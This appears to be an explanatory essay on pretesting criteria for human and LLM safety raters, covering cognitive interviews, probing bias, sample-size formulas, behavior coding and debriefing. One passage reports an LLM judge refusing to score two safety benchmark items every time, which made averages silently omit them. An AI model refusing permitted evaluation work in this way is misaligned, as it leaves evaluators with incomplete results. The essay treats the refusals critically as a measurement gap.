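Ericsson and Simon compare three ways to find out whether someone solving a problem had a particular intermediate goal. If the researcher names the goal and asks whether the person used it, a "yes" is weak evidence, since the person could say it without remembering anything. Asking whether they had any such goals and, if so, which ones gives better evidence. The evidence is strongest when the person mentions the goal without being asked. The same ranking applies to the rater who murmured about the dog.

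A leading probe can also change how a rater labels later items. Ericsson and Simon warn that asking for a certain kind of information may hint at what matters in the task. A rater who has just been asked about the user's wishes might start to take them into account from the next item on. The interviewer would then observe a real misreading that the interview had caused. To guard against this, a team could collect labels for all the test items before probing and analyze only those labels, though raters would then remember less of their thinking when the questions come.

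Even a neutrally worded probe can create the appearance of a problem. Garas, Blair and Conrad (2003), in *Inside the Black Box*, analyzed transcripts of 20 interviews by four experienced interviewers. In one, a man said that getting AIDS was an "extremely serious" threat to a person's health, which was one of the answer options. The interviewer asked what he thought the question was asking. He replied that he was "kind of confused maybe" and that it might depend on a person's size, health or age. The interviewer then suggested that the question might be about how fast the disease progresses or the chances of dying, and the man agreed. Much of the problem recorded in the transcript therefore came from the interviewer.

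Garas and colleagues explain such exchanges by the norms of conversation. People expect each remark to be relevant, so someone who is asked another question about a good answer may conclude that something was wrong and, to be cooperative, find a problem to talk about.

The transcripts contained 987 probes, of which 41% were about the meaning of a term or phrase. Of the 257 exchanges in which the person's reply to such a probe bore on whether there was a problem, only 10.1% led to a description of a specific one. Four independent judges also assessed the exchanges. When a person described a problem after the interviewer had followed up a sign of trouble, at least one judge agreed in 23 of 29 cases, compared with 14 of 26 when there had been no sign of trouble before the probe. The interviewers themselves reported problems in 22 of the 29 cases and 16 of the 26. Garas and colleagues call both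 differences statistically significant, but on these counts a standard test supports only the difference in the judges' assessments, and only narrowly.

According to Presser and colleagues, Beatty (2004) examined a set of cognitive interviews and found another kind of probe that seemed to cause difficulty. He distinguished "re-orienting" probes, which bring people back to choosing an answer, from "elaborating" probes, which ask for further information. People who received re-orienting probes had little difficulty choosing an answer, but those who received elaborating probes had considerable difficulty. In a rating task, "So which label would you give it?" is a re-orienting probe, and "Tell me more about the risk to the dog" is an elaborating one. The elaborating probe could easily make a rater doubt a clear case by prompting them to think of new considerations. But interviewers may also ask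 for more information when people are already struggling, so the probes may not have caused the difficulty.

Beatty also counted the remarks interviewers made apart from reading out the questions. Less than a tenth were the probes that textbooks associate with cognitive interviewing, such as "What were you thinking?" The rest included repeating something the person had said to confirm it, asking for more, clarifying the question and giving feedback such as "I know what you mean." A written script covers only a small part of such a conversation, so a team that wants to know whether its interviewers led the raters has to listen to the recordings.

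### Probing freely or only on evidence

If unprompted probes create problems, an interviewer could probe only when the person shows a sign of trouble. Conrad and Blair tested this with eight interviewers, who each conducted five interviews about a questionnaire with 49 substantive questions on topics such as nutrition, health care and computer use. These 40 interviews are probably at least four times as many as an ordinary pretest includes.

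Four interviewers had more than five years' experience and used their usual methods. The other four were less experienced, and Conrad and Blair trained them for two days in "conditional" probing. These interviewers asked people to think aloud and stepped in only after a sign of trouble, such as a long silence, halting speech or an explicit complaint. They then described what they had noticed, for example, "You took some time to answer; can you tell me why?" Conrad and Blair limited probing in this way because, as Ericsson and Simon had reasoned, a person with nothing to report may embellish when pressed.

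In one interview, a respondent hesitated when asked whether the federal government should repay states for the cost of transporting radioactive waste. The interviewer asked about the pause and learned that he was unsure whether the federal government or the states were producing the waste. The probe clarified a difficulty that his hesitation had already shown.

Four trained coders then listened to all 40 interviews and decided whether each question had caused a problem each time someone asked it. The table compares the two groups, using kappa to measure agreement.

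| | Usual methods | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|
| Probes that followed up a possible sign of trouble | 13% | 61% |
| Probes about a term without any sign of trouble | 36% | 5% |
| Interviewer and coder agree on whether there was a problem | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Two coders agree on whether there was a problem | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Interviewer and coder agree on the type of problem | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The experienced interviewers probed 4.2 times as often and reported 1.5 times as many problems. Among the three measures of agreement, only the difference in the third row was statistically significant, and even the higher figure there is low. Kappa tends to be low when one of the answers is rare, as problems were here, but the raw counts also show little agreement. The four coders had all heard the same recordings, yet the number of problems per question fell from 0.42 when counting those identified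 by at least one coder to 0.09 when a second coder had to agree, and all four agreed on almost none.

The groups of interviewers also differed in experience and education, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the probing technique from the effect of who used it. Presser and colleagues suggest that the conditional interviewers may have agreed more with the coders partly because they had learned what to count as a problem, whereas the experienced interviewers received no definition. Conrad and Blair reply that the coders all had the same training, yet on the conventional interviews they agreed with each other no better than with the interviewers. That answers the objection about definitions, but experienced interviewers might still conduct conversations that are harder to interpret, whatever their technique. The 20 conventional interviews also appear to be the ones Garas and colleagues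 analyzed, so the two papers are not independent support.

The experiment also did not measure which problems were real. The additional problems that experienced interviewers reported could be imaginary, or they could be real ones that the conditional interviewers missed.

Conrad and Blair's later paper, *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews* (2009), compares conditional probing with "discretionary" probing, in which interviewers probe whenever they think it appropriate. Agreement was again low. Conditional interviewers again found fewer potential problems, but judges agreed more about them. When interviewers in either group probed beyond what a person had reported, they tended to see a problem where most judges saw none. Conrad and Blair call these false alarms, which is slightly too strong, because judges listening to a recording cannot establish that a problem does not trouble real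 respondents.

Across all the interviews, the judges did agree fairly well on which questions most needed repair. One remark in one interview is therefore weak evidence for rewriting a criterion, but repeated trouble with the same criterion deserves attention.

Strict conditional probing has a serious drawback for safety raters, because the interviewer waits for a sign of trouble and a rater who misreads a criterion may answer fluently. The rater in the constructed interview did not pause or complain before clicking "unsafe." If she had said less while thinking aloud, an interviewer using only conditional probes would have moved on to the next item.

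An interviewer in a survey pretest seldom knows a person's true answer, but in a rating task, whoever writes the criterion can decide beforehand how each test item should be labeled. An unexpected label is then itself a sign of trouble and gives the interviewer a reason to ask about it. The interviewer should also ask about some of the expected labels, both because raters would soon notice if questions followed only their mistakes and because a rater can reach the right label for the wrong reason. For example, if the criterion covers only the response, a rater who mistakenly judges the whole conversation will still correctly mark the response unsafe when both it and the request are harmful.

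### Finding defects or mapping meanings

Conrad and Blair see the essential aims of pretesting as detecting and repairing problems, so for them an interview succeeds if it uncovers a fault that the author can fix. Other researchers, many of them influenced by interpretive sociology, want to know what a question means to the people who answer it. They compare interviews to learn the range of meanings, whether or not any of them counts as a fault, and this usually takes more interviews. In slides responding to a paper on the method, Willis jokes that studying how questions function "doesn't pay the bills," but points out that it was the original purpose of bringing psychology into survey research.

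The two aims lead to different conclusions when raters disagree over values. One example is the rater who judged only the reply and thought such a polite refusal makes cruelty seem normal. An interviewer looking for defects may conclude that the criterion worked, since the rater understood it. But one who expects to deliver a list of problems may include this disagreement, and the author may then tighten the wording until the rater complies. That would be reasonable if the rate should measure compliance with a company's policy. If it should represent what the public considers harmful, the revision would remove the opinion the evaluation was meant to collect.

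An interviewer mapping the meanings of "harmful" would record that some raters use it only for responses that help someone do damage, while others also use it for responses that make damage seem acceptable. This is more informative, but the author must still choose between the meanings or report them separately.

The aim should therefore depend on how much the author has already decided. If the author can say in advance how each test item should be labeled, looking for defects is enough. If not, mapping the raters' readings should come first, since none of them is wrong yet. In the image study by Wang and colleagues, for example, a few interviews with the question "Who were you thinking of?" might have shown which "other people" the raters had in mind before the researchers collected thousands of ratings.

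### Interviews with working annotators

Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) used cognitive interviewing in a real annotation project, described in *Annotator in the Loop*. Their raters labeled 11,973 online news comments for six qualities that can help or hinder conversation between opposing groups: reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, alienation and moral outrage. Although the project did not evaluate safety, these concepts are about as open to interpretation as "harmful."

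The researchers hired raters through a staffing agency. They report seven raters in the abstract but describe two groups of four in the methods, and seven people answered the demographic survey at the end. Each candidate had a 30-minute cognitive interview, in which they labeled training examples and explained their choices aloud. By Ericsson and Simon's standard, the candidates were explaining, not thinking aloud. The interviews were mainly meant to find people who could articulate their reasoning. People chosen for that ability may give unusually good feedback on a definition, but they are not typical crowd workers.

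Each group of raters had three 90-minute training sessions, in which they labeled examples on their own and then discussed where they disagreed. The researchers revised the definitions in response and finalized them at the end of training. During the ten weeks of annotation, a researcher met each group every week to go over difficult examples and the previous week's results, using some cognitive interviewing methods.

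These conversations revealed differences in how raters understood terms, which agreement scores could not explain. "Compassion," for instance, could mean taking another person's perspective or feeling empathy, and empathy could mean understanding someone's thoughts or sharing their emotions. Raters were still finding new difficulties in the definitions weeks after they started, which suggests that a single interview before rating begins would miss some.

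Schmer-Galunder and colleagues compared agreement among their raters with agreement in an earlier dataset of similar size. Crowd workers had labeled that dataset from a template and could not give feedback. Both columns show Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that can be read like kappa.

| Quality | Crowd workers | Interviewed and trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Constructiveness | 0.314 | 0.435 |
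| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Empathy | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |

Agreement was higher for every quality, by 0.248 on average. The comparison is evidence that the whole package made labels more consistent, but it can't isolate the effect of the interviews. The new raters were also selected, trained at length, given feedback on their own agreement and brought together for weekly discussions, and they used revised definitions. Any of these could have raised agreement. The revised definitions may have helped on their own. In two earlier pilot studies with 40 crowd workers each, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 before the researchers refined the definitions and from 0.12 to 0.43 afterwards.

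Schmer-Galunder and colleagues also acknowledge that alpha does not reflect the quality of the labels. People who discuss hard cases every week tend to converge on one reading, which may not be the author's. One rater wrote that long debates about the definitions had influenced the group's ratings. Another recalled that annotators had to devise more specific definitions as the project went on, although the official ones no longer changed.

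A stronger test would randomly assign raters to the original criterion or to one revised after cognitive interviews, give both groups the same training, and compare their labels with ones the author had fixed in advance. An easier check would be to have the two discussion groups label the same comments without consulting each other. If raters agreed within each group but not across groups, the meetings had produced two different interpretations of the definitions.

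## How many interviews are enough

A team that interviews five raters may happen to pick five who read the criterion as intended, and conclude that the wording works even though other raters would misread it. The risk of missing a misreading depends on how common it is, how easily an interviewer notices it, and how many raters the team interviews.

Textbook authors disagree about the right number. *Sample size for pre-tests of questionnaires* (Perneger, Courvoisier and colleagues, 2014) found recommendations ranging from 5–8 participants to 25–75, with little rationale beyond available resources. *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting* (2011), by Blair and Conrad, who also tested conditional probing, had already proposed a way to calculate the number.

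### The detection formula

Let *p* be the share of interviews in which a problem occurs, and *d* the chance that someone notices it when it does. One interview then reveals the problem with probability *dp* and fails to reveal it with probability 1 − *dp*. If the interviews are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *dp*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the problem at least once is therefore:

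*P* = 1 − (1 − *dp*)ⁿ

To find how many interviews a given *P* requires, rearrange this as (1 − *dp*)ⁿ = 1 − *P* and take logarithms:

*n* = log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *dp*)

Suppose a misreading occurs in 5% of interviews and the interviewer always notices it. To have a 95% chance of noticing it at least once, the team needs log(0.05) / log(0.95), or about 58 interviews. If the interviewer notices it only 40% of the times it occurs, the chance of noticing it in any one interview falls from 5% to 2%, and the team needs about 148 interviews.

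The table gives more results, rounded to the nearest interview. The formula is ordinary probability and applies to raters as well as survey respondents, but the values of *p* and *d* are assumptions.

| Interviews in which the misreading occurs | 80% chance, always noticed | 80% chance, noticed 40% of the time | 95% chance, always noticed | 95% chance, noticed 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
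| 1% | 160 | 402 | 298 | 747 |
| 5% | 31 | 80 | 58 | 148 |
| 10% | 15 | 39 | 28 | 73 |
| 30% | 5 | 13 | 8 | 23 |

The last row applies to the constructed evaluation if 30% of raters consistently judge the user's request along with the response. Five interviews would have an 83% chance of revealing this if the interviewer always noticed it, but only a 47% chance if the interviewer noticed it 40% of the time.

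Misreadings probably have a low *d* because, as Blair and Conrad point out, people who misunderstand a question are less likely to get stuck than people who cannot understand it at all. In a rating task, *d* also depends on the items, since only an item that pairs a harmful request with a safe refusal would reveal that a rater is judging the request as well as the response. Adding such an item takes much less work than 15 more interviews.

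A team cannot use the formula to find its exact sample size, because nobody can measure *p* and *d* separately. A problem seen in 2% of interviews might occur in 2% and always be noticed, or occur in 5% and usually be missed. The formula is useful mainly for seeing what a planned number of interviews could miss.

### Common problems and serious problems

Blair and Conrad distinguish a problem's prevalence, which is *p*, from its severity, which is how much it affects the answer when it occurs. Suppose the question "Do you own a car?" is meant to include small trucks. Some respondents will not count small trucks as cars, but only those who own a small truck and no other car will answer incorrectly. Severity also depends on the answer format. A respondent who forgets to count books bought as gifts will give too low a number if asked for one, but may still choose the correct category if the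 options are broad.

In the constructed evaluation, 30% of raters misread the criterion (the prevalence) and mislabel 20% of items as a result (a measure of severity). Multiplying the two gives the error of six percentage points in the measured rate. The detection formula does not include severity, so a serious misreading is no easier to find than a trivial one unless it also leaves clearer signs.

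A rare misreading can matter when a developer wants to find individual dangerous outputs. Suppose 5% of raters assume that fiction cannot be harmful, but the author counts working weapon instructions as harmful in any form. Four of 1,000 outputs are stories with such instructions, and a different rater labels each story. The misreading lowers the measured rate of harmful responses by only 0.02 percentage points on average, but there is a 19% chance that at least one story is labeled safe. Even if every interview included such a story and the interviewer always noticed the misreading, a pretest with 20 interviews would have a 36% chance of including no rater who makes it.

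Collecting three ratings per item and taking the majority would help more in this case. If raters are drawn separately for each story, the chance that the majority passes at least one of the four falls from 19% to about 3%. Majority voting guards against rare misreadings, which a few interviews would probably miss. It cannot correct widespread misreadings, but a few interviews can reveal them.

### An experiment with damaged questions

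To see how many problems small pretests miss, Blair and Conrad took 60 already pretested questions from major surveys and rewrote each one so that it would probably cause at least one problem. Ten interviewers, who did not know about the planted flaws, each interviewed nine members of the public in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They asked people to think aloud and then used probes they had written after studying the questionnaire, which they could revise after five interviews. Two coders working together identified 210 different problems across the 90 interviews, including some that nobody had planted.

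The researchers then simulated smaller pretests by drawing 90 random samples of five interviews from the pool, 90 samples of ten, and so on. The table shows percentages of the 210 problems.

| Interviews in the sample | Problems found, on average | Problems with a better than even chance of being found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 12% |
| 10 | about 33% | 22% |
| 20 | 50% | 45% |
| 50 | 80% | 94% |
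| 90 | 100% | 100% |

Samples of five interviews found about 47 of the 210 problems on average, which would look like a productive pretest to a team that did not know about the other 163. The number found also varied considerably between samples, with a standard deviation of eight problems.

*The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings* (Blair, Conrad and colleagues, 2006), an earlier report on the experiment, also counts repeated sightings of the same problem. Samples of 50 interviews contained 665 sightings on average, or about 13 per interview, so the average problem appeared in roughly 6% of interviews. If all the problems had been equally common, the detection formula implies that 20 interviews would have found 73% of them and 50 would have found 96%. The actual shares were lower because some problems were common and many were rare. A team that plans as if every problem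 were of average prevalence will therefore overestimate how many it will find.

The last row is 100% by definition, because the 210 problems are the ones the coders found in the 90 interviews. More interviews might have revealed others. Some of the 210 may also have been false alarms, which the experiment did not distinguish from real problems. An isolated false alarm looks like a rare problem in these data, so part of the continuing rise may come from false alarms.

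The experiment tested a survey questionnaire with 60 flawed questions, but a rating instrument may have only a few criteria, so the number of problems in the experiment is a poor guide to how many a safety team should expect. Additional interviews will probably keep finding rarer problems in rating instruments too, because this follows from the formula whenever some problems are more common than others.

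### Did the small samples find the worst problems?

Missing half the problems would matter less if the missed ones were harmless. Blair and Conrad asked three questionnaire design experts to estimate how often each problem would occur in a real survey and rate how badly it would distort an answer, from 1 to 10. They multiplied the two figures to get an "impact" score, then averaged it across the experts.

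Small samples revealed a larger share of the high-impact problems than of the others, but still missed some. With 25 interviews, about a fifth of the high-impact problems had less than a 50% chance of being found. It took 75 interviews for all of them to have a better than 75% chance.

These ratings are weak evidence about which problems are serious, because the average correlation between experts' impact scores was only 0.23, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Blair and Conrad defend averaging the scores by citing a study by Kristen Olson in which six experts also disagreed, but their average ratings still identified questions with more inaccurate answers.

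The score also includes expected frequency, so a problem that the experts correctly expected to be common scores high and turns up early. Finding high-impact problems early therefore does not show that small samples are good at finding severe ones. Each expert's frequency and severity ratings were also strongly correlated (0.76 on average). The most severe flaws may really have been the most common, or the experts may have had trouble judging severity separately from frequency.

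### The case for small samples

Gordon Willis defended small samples in a 2005 guide that Blair and Conrad quote. He argued that cognitive interviews are not meant for statistical estimation and that one can be enough to establish a problem. Suppose a rater asks whether "response" includes the model's reasoning, which the screen shows above its reply. If the criterion's author had not considered this, they learn of the gap from that one question, and hearing it from 20 more raters would add little.

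Blair and Conrad accept that one interview can be decisive but reply that nobody knows whether it will be the fifth or the fiftieth. The two sides also have different goals. Willis (2018), in *Current Developments in the Cognitive Testing of Survey Questions*, cites Blair and Conrad's figure of 50 or more interviews to find all the problems, but says that researchers who just want to improve a questionnaire may rely on very few. A safety team can likewise use very few interviews to fix the most obvious faults in a draft, but it needs many more to claim that raters understand the final criterion.

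Perneger and colleagues calculated how common a problem could be even if no interview reveals it. After five interviews that reveal no problem, the upper 95% confidence limit for a problem's prevalence is 45%, so a team cannot rule out that 30% of raters misread the criterion. The limit is 26% after ten interviews and 10% after 30. These figures assume that the interviewer notices every problem. Perneger and colleagues recommend 30 participants as a default. A team that wants to see a problem twice before changing the wording needs almost twice as many interviews as to see it once. For a problem with 30% prevalence, an 80% chance of seeing it twice takes nine interviews instead of five.

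Willis also argued that careful selection of participants, called purposive selection, can compensate for small numbers. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 2 Addendum* (2016) requires it for federal cognitive interview studies. Suppose a misreading affects 5% of all raters but 20% of those who are new to safety work. A team that interviews only newcomers needs about 13 interviews instead of 58 for a 95% chance of seeing it, assuming the interviewer always notices. But the team has to guess correctly which group will have trouble, and it cannot treat the 20% as an estimate for all raters.

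The same document recommends testing in rounds, with revisions between them. A problem with 5% prevalence that the revisions leave untouched has a 79% chance of appearing in three rounds of ten interviews, the same as in a single round of 30. Testing in rounds lets the team try out its revisions, although only the last ten interviews test the final wording.

Under the federal guidelines, researchers can stop at "saturation," when further interviews bring little new information. This is a sensible way to judge whether the interviews have found the common problems, but it is unreliable for rare ones. A problem that affects 5% of respondents has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten interviews, even if the interviewer would always notice it.

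### When the raters come from one trained team

The formula assumes that participants are selected at random and that interviews are independent. Purposive selection breaks the first assumption, and it can affect *p* and *d* in opposite directions. Blair and Conrad cite a study in which more educated respondents gave more useful verbal reports, so selecting them should raise *d*. But Perneger and colleagues suggest that less educated people are more likely to have trouble with the questions, so selecting more educated people would lower *p*. The most articulate raters may be the easiest to learn from but also the least likely to misread the criterion.

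Training can break the second assumption. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), an annotation project about arguments with unstated parts, one expert took all the annotators through the guidelines, answered their questions about interpretation and gave feedback on their practice labels to prevent systematic misunderstandings. But if the trainer misunderstands the guidelines, the whole team may learn the same misreading.

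In an extreme case, 30% of trainers pass a misreading on to everyone they train, and the rest pass it on to nobody. Interviewing eight raters from one randomly chosen team then gives at most a 30% chance of seeing the misreading. If the interviewer always notices it, interviewing one rater gives the same chance. The formula gives a 94% chance for eight independent interviews, but the raters would have to come from eight separately trained teams.

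The pretest is easier if the same team will also do the real ratings, because its shared training means that either everyone has the misreading or nobody does. If everyone has it and the interviewer has a 40% chance of noticing it in each interview, six interviews give a 95% chance of noticing it at least once. The result applies only to that team, so the developer would need to repeat the pretest after hiring a new group with a different trainer.

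The formula also assumes that each interview offers an independent chance to notice the problem. An interviewer who has never thought of a particular reading may overlook it in every interview, and a coder who expects a question to perform well may repeatedly miss its problems. Blair and Conrad warn that such expectations make each additional interview less useful. Having several people conduct the interviews and review the recordings is one way to limit this.

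*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) describes another training exercise, in which two annotators studied a guide and 90 worked examples with the correct labels and written reasons. On 30 new, deliberately difficult items, they agreed about as well as the project's original coders had (kappa of 0.52 for a choice among five labels). The paper concludes that the training made the annotators converge on a strict rule about which texts share a policy domain, but could not alone show whether that rule was right. A safety team that wants to test its written criterion should therefore interview some raters before training them, because a trainer's explanation can hide a fault in the text.

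## Behavior coding, debriefing and constructed cases

A team without the resources for 58 interviews can still try out its draft instrument on 58 raters and watch what they do. Some will ask what the criterion means or change a label they have just chosen. Counting these signs of difficulty takes little effort, but it misses raters who confidently misread a criterion. To find those raters, the team can ask everyone the same follow-up questions, or include constructed cases that raters would label differently depending on how they read the criterion.

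### What coders count in a survey interview

Charles Cannell and his colleagues at the University of Michigan developed behavior coding in the 1960s, at first mainly to check on interviewers, and later applied it to the questions. In *New Techniques for Pretesting Survey Questions*, Cannell, Oksenberg and colleagues (1989) found that one talkative interviewer could dominate the meeting after a conventional pretest while others fell silent, so the researchers wanted counts instead of relying on the discussion.

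One study used 60 questions from existing health surveys. Six interviewers each asked ten people the questions by telephone. Coders listened to the recordings and noted whether the interviewer read each question exactly, changed it slightly, changed its meaning or stopped partway through. They also coded what the respondent did.

| Code | What the respondent does |
|---|---|
| Interruption | Answers before the interviewer has finished the question |
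| Clarification | Asks for an explanation or a repeat, or voices doubt about the meaning |
| Adequate answer | Gives the kind of answer the question asks for |
| Qualified answer | Gives such an answer but expresses doubt about its accuracy |
| Inadequate answer | Gives an answer that does not meet the question's objective |
| Don't know | Says so, or something equivalent |
| Refusal | Declines to answer |

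Every code except "adequate answer" counts as a sign of trouble. An adequate answer may still be false, since the coder knows only that it fits the question.

A behavior counts once per interview, however often the respondent repeats it. Its rate for a question is the number of interviews in which it occurred, divided by the number in which the interviewer asked the question. If 60 people hear a question and nine ask what it means, the clarification rate is 15%. Cannell and colleagues treated a question as needing attention when a rate reached 15%. They call the figure arbitrary, but could fairly easily identify a fault in questions that reached it. With 60 interviews, an observed rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 26%, so a question at 13% may be no better than one at 15%.

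By this standard, 15 of the 60 questions drew too many requests for clarification and 36 drew too many inadequate answers, although major surveys had already used most of the 60. The rates seem to reflect the questions more than the people involved, because much the same questions stood out when a different organization's interviewers put them to 50 other people. The coding was fairly reliable. When a second person coded a sample of the interviews, kappa was 0.93 for requests for clarification and 0.85 for inadequate answers, but only 0.56 for qualified answers.

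Coders can agree this well partly because they record what people do and not why. One question asked whether high blood pressure affects the chances of heart disease, with options from "definitely increases" to "definitely does not increase." Respondents gave an inadequate answer in 77% of interviews. The coders could explain this figure because they had heard the recordings, in which people said only "definitely" or "probably," which could have meant either "increases" or "does not increase."

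*Improving Survey Quality Through Pretesting*, by DeMaio, Rothgeb and Hess of the US Census Bureau, also warns that behavior coding locates a problem but may not identify its cause. The paper suggests asking coders for written comments. In one of their pretests, interviewers asked how much a household had spent on food at a supermarket, not counting items such as pet food or cigarettes. Only 70% of respondents gave a usable answer, and the coders noted that some had replied that they didn't smoke.

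### Whole exchanges and response times

Van der Zouwen and Smit, whose work Presser and colleagues describe, code the whole sequence of question and answer, because a count of separate behaviors does not show how an exchange ended. A respondent who asks what a question means and answers properly after an explanation has had less trouble than one who never gives a usable answer. A sequence is "paradigmatic" if the interviewer reads the question correctly, the respondent picks one of the options and the interviewer records it correctly. It is "problematic" if something goes wrong but they resolve it, and "inadequate" if they do not. A question needs revision if too few of its sequences are paradigmatic. In a survey of older people, this approach gave very similar results to simple behavior counts, so its main benefit is to show which problems respondents overcame.

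Normal rates vary widely. *Methods of Behavior Coding of Survey Interviews* (Ongena and Dijkstra, 2006), which compares 48 coding schemes, cites a survey in which the share of paradigmatic sequences ranged from 35% to 95% across questions. In *Analysis of Quality of Proxy Questions in Health Surveys by Behavior Coding* (Benítez, Padilla and Ongena), the share ranged from 28% to 76% when 29 people answered questions about another person's disability. A fixed cut-off such as 15% would flag nearly everything in a difficult questionnaire and very little in an easy one. Comparing questions within the same questionnaire is more informative.

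Computers can also record how long each answer takes, at almost no cost. In one study that Presser and colleagues review, Draisma and Dijkstra checked answers against outside information and found that inaccurate answers tended to take longer and to come with more expressions of uncertainty. Other studies found that respondents' certainty was unrelated to their accuracy, or even that more certain respondents were less accurate. A long pause may mean either confusion or careful thought.

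### Signs of trouble on a rating screen

Raters have no interviewer to interrupt or question, but the rating software can log what they do. For web surveys, Presser and colleagues report a recommendation to examine response times, returns to earlier pages, entry errors and where people quit. The table adapts this idea to raters and LLM judges, but the adaptation has not been tested.

| Sign in a survey interview | Substitute for a rater | Substitute for an LLM judge |
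|---|---|---|
| Asks for clarification | Writes to the team or returns to the guidelines | None |
| Expresses doubt about an answer | Changes a label or leaves a doubtful comment | Gives different labels in repeated runs |
| Gives an inadequate answer | Writes a comment in place of a label | Returns an output that is not one of the labels |
| Says "don't know" or refuses | Skips the item | Refuses to judge |

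Raters can show these signs only if the trial allows it. A rater who has no skip button and is paid per item will just choose a label. The team should therefore provide a skip button, a comment box and a way to ask questions, and pay raters for their time during the trial instead of per item. Even then, the absence of these signs is weak evidence that raters had no trouble. In the image study by Wang and colleagues, a third of the raters never used the comment box.

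Each sign also has innocent explanations. A rater who returns to the guidelines may be diligent, and one who changes a label may be correcting a misclick. Response times depend heavily on output length, so it makes sense to compare raters only on the same item.

The survey method of counting needs one change because a survey respondent usually hears a question once, while a rater may apply the same criterion to 100 outputs. If a rater has an independent 2% chance of returning to the guidelines on each item, there is an 87% chance that they will do so at least once in 100 items. The share of raters who ever return to the guidelines would therefore be high for almost any criterion. It is more useful to calculate the share of raters who showed the sign on each item.

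Suppose 40 raters label the same 100 outputs, and on a typical item one of them returns to the guidelines. On a refusal that warns about a garden product dangerous to dogs, ten do. That rate of 25%, compared with the usual 2.5%, suggests that the instrument gives too little guidance on refusals that contain a warning. If similar refusals also stand out, the team has a good idea of what to clarify. It still doesn't know whether the raters found the answer in the guidelines or guessed.

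### Refusals and disagreement among LLM judges

Refusals by an LLM judge are easy to count, but a scoring program can also drop them unnoticed. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used Claude to score several Portuguese-language models on a benchmark with six safety items. Claude refused to score any model's response to two of the items, whatever the response contained. The API returns such a refusal as a normal reply rather than an error, so the scoring program averaged the other four items, and the report did not show that two were missing. The researchers found the same gap in all eight of the project's earlier result files for the benchmark.

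The judge refused two items every time and the others never, a pattern that a single refusal rate of one in three would have hidden. Because the refusals depended on the item and not on the response, they reveal little about how Claude understood the scoring criterion. But they change what the average represents. If a judge refuses to score the most dangerous requests, the average describes a model's behavior only on the milder ones. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored items beside each average and recommend that evaluators report a judge's refusals for each item.

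Disagreement among judges is harder to interpret. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge GPT-4o-Mini's responses by six yes-or-no criteria. One group of 300 requests concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions about people, and another group of 56 involved more obvious harm, such as violence and crime. The table shows how often two judges agreed on the English responses, with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, in parentheses.

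| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and other obvious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95.5% (0.90) |
| Is the response safe? | 73.8% (−0.04) | 92.0% (0.60) |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% (0.19) | 90.2% (0.78) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% (0.54) | 77.2% (0.52) |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% (0.13) | 80.6% (0.52) |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 85.4% (0.19) | 53.8% (0.03) |

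The judges agreed well on whether a model had refused to help with something violent, which is usually plain from the text. When they judged whether financial and similar advice was safe, pairs of judges gave the same label about three quarters of the time, but alpha was slightly below zero. One judge with a different reading can cause this. If five judges label every response "safe" and a sixth labels every response "unsafe," pairs of judges agree two thirds of the time, yet alpha is −0.2.

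Something similar happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly accepted it. Both readings of "safe" are defensible unless the instrument rules one out, so the disagreement probably comes from an ambiguous criterion rather than a defect in one judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no reference labels to show which judge was right.

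They also translated responses into five other languages and reworded them in ten ways, then checked whether each judge still gave the same label. Many labels changed, but not every change is a mistake by the judge. The translations came from an automatic service and may contain errors. The rewordings included a more cautious and a more enthusiastic version of each response, and the cautious version may deserve a different label for "warnings."

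GPT-4o-Mini gave the same label for the safety of the advice in all six languages every time. A team that used it as its only judge would have seen no sign that another model interpreted "safe" differently.

### Why a confident misreading leaves no trace

People who misunderstand a question without realizing it have no reason to ask for clarification. Cannell and colleagues could measure how often this happened because some of their interviews included follow-up questions, such as whether the person counted bacon as red meat. Of the 18 questions they investigated this way, 12 had comprehension problems in at least 15% of interviews, but people asked for clarification that often on only five of those 12.

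For example, the interviewers asked whether people had done any exercise, sports or physically active hobbies in the past four weeks. They then asked those who said no whether they had got any exercise at all, and about a third mentioned some, mostly walking. Other respondents had counted walking when they answered the first question. Cannell and colleagues observed that respondents did not seem to doubt their own interpretations, even when these were mistaken.

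Raters probably behave the same way. A rater who wrongly thinks the criterion covers the user's request sees the words "poison my neighbor's dog" and clicks "unsafe." She doesn't return to the guidelines, skip the item or leave a comment. She may be faster than the raters who understood the criterion, because she can decide before reading the response. A team that treats slow answers as a sign of trouble would then miss her and flag raters who understood the criterion.

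An LLM judge that misreads a criterion can likewise return a valid label every time and repeat the misreading in every run. Seeing few problems is therefore weak evidence that a person or model has understood the criterion.

### Asking everyone the same follow-up questions

In a standardized debriefing, people complete the task as usual and then answer follow-up questions with fixed wording. It covers fewer points than a cognitive interview, but a team can include it in a large trial and estimate how common each interpretation is.

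The US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics used this method when they redesigned the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. According to DeMaio and colleagues, interviewers asked people who held several jobs how they had chosen which one to report as their main job. The survey's designers meant the job with the most hours, but only 63% of these respondents had chosen on that basis. The rest had answered reasonably but understood "main job" differently. The result suggested that the questionnaire itself might need to define the term.

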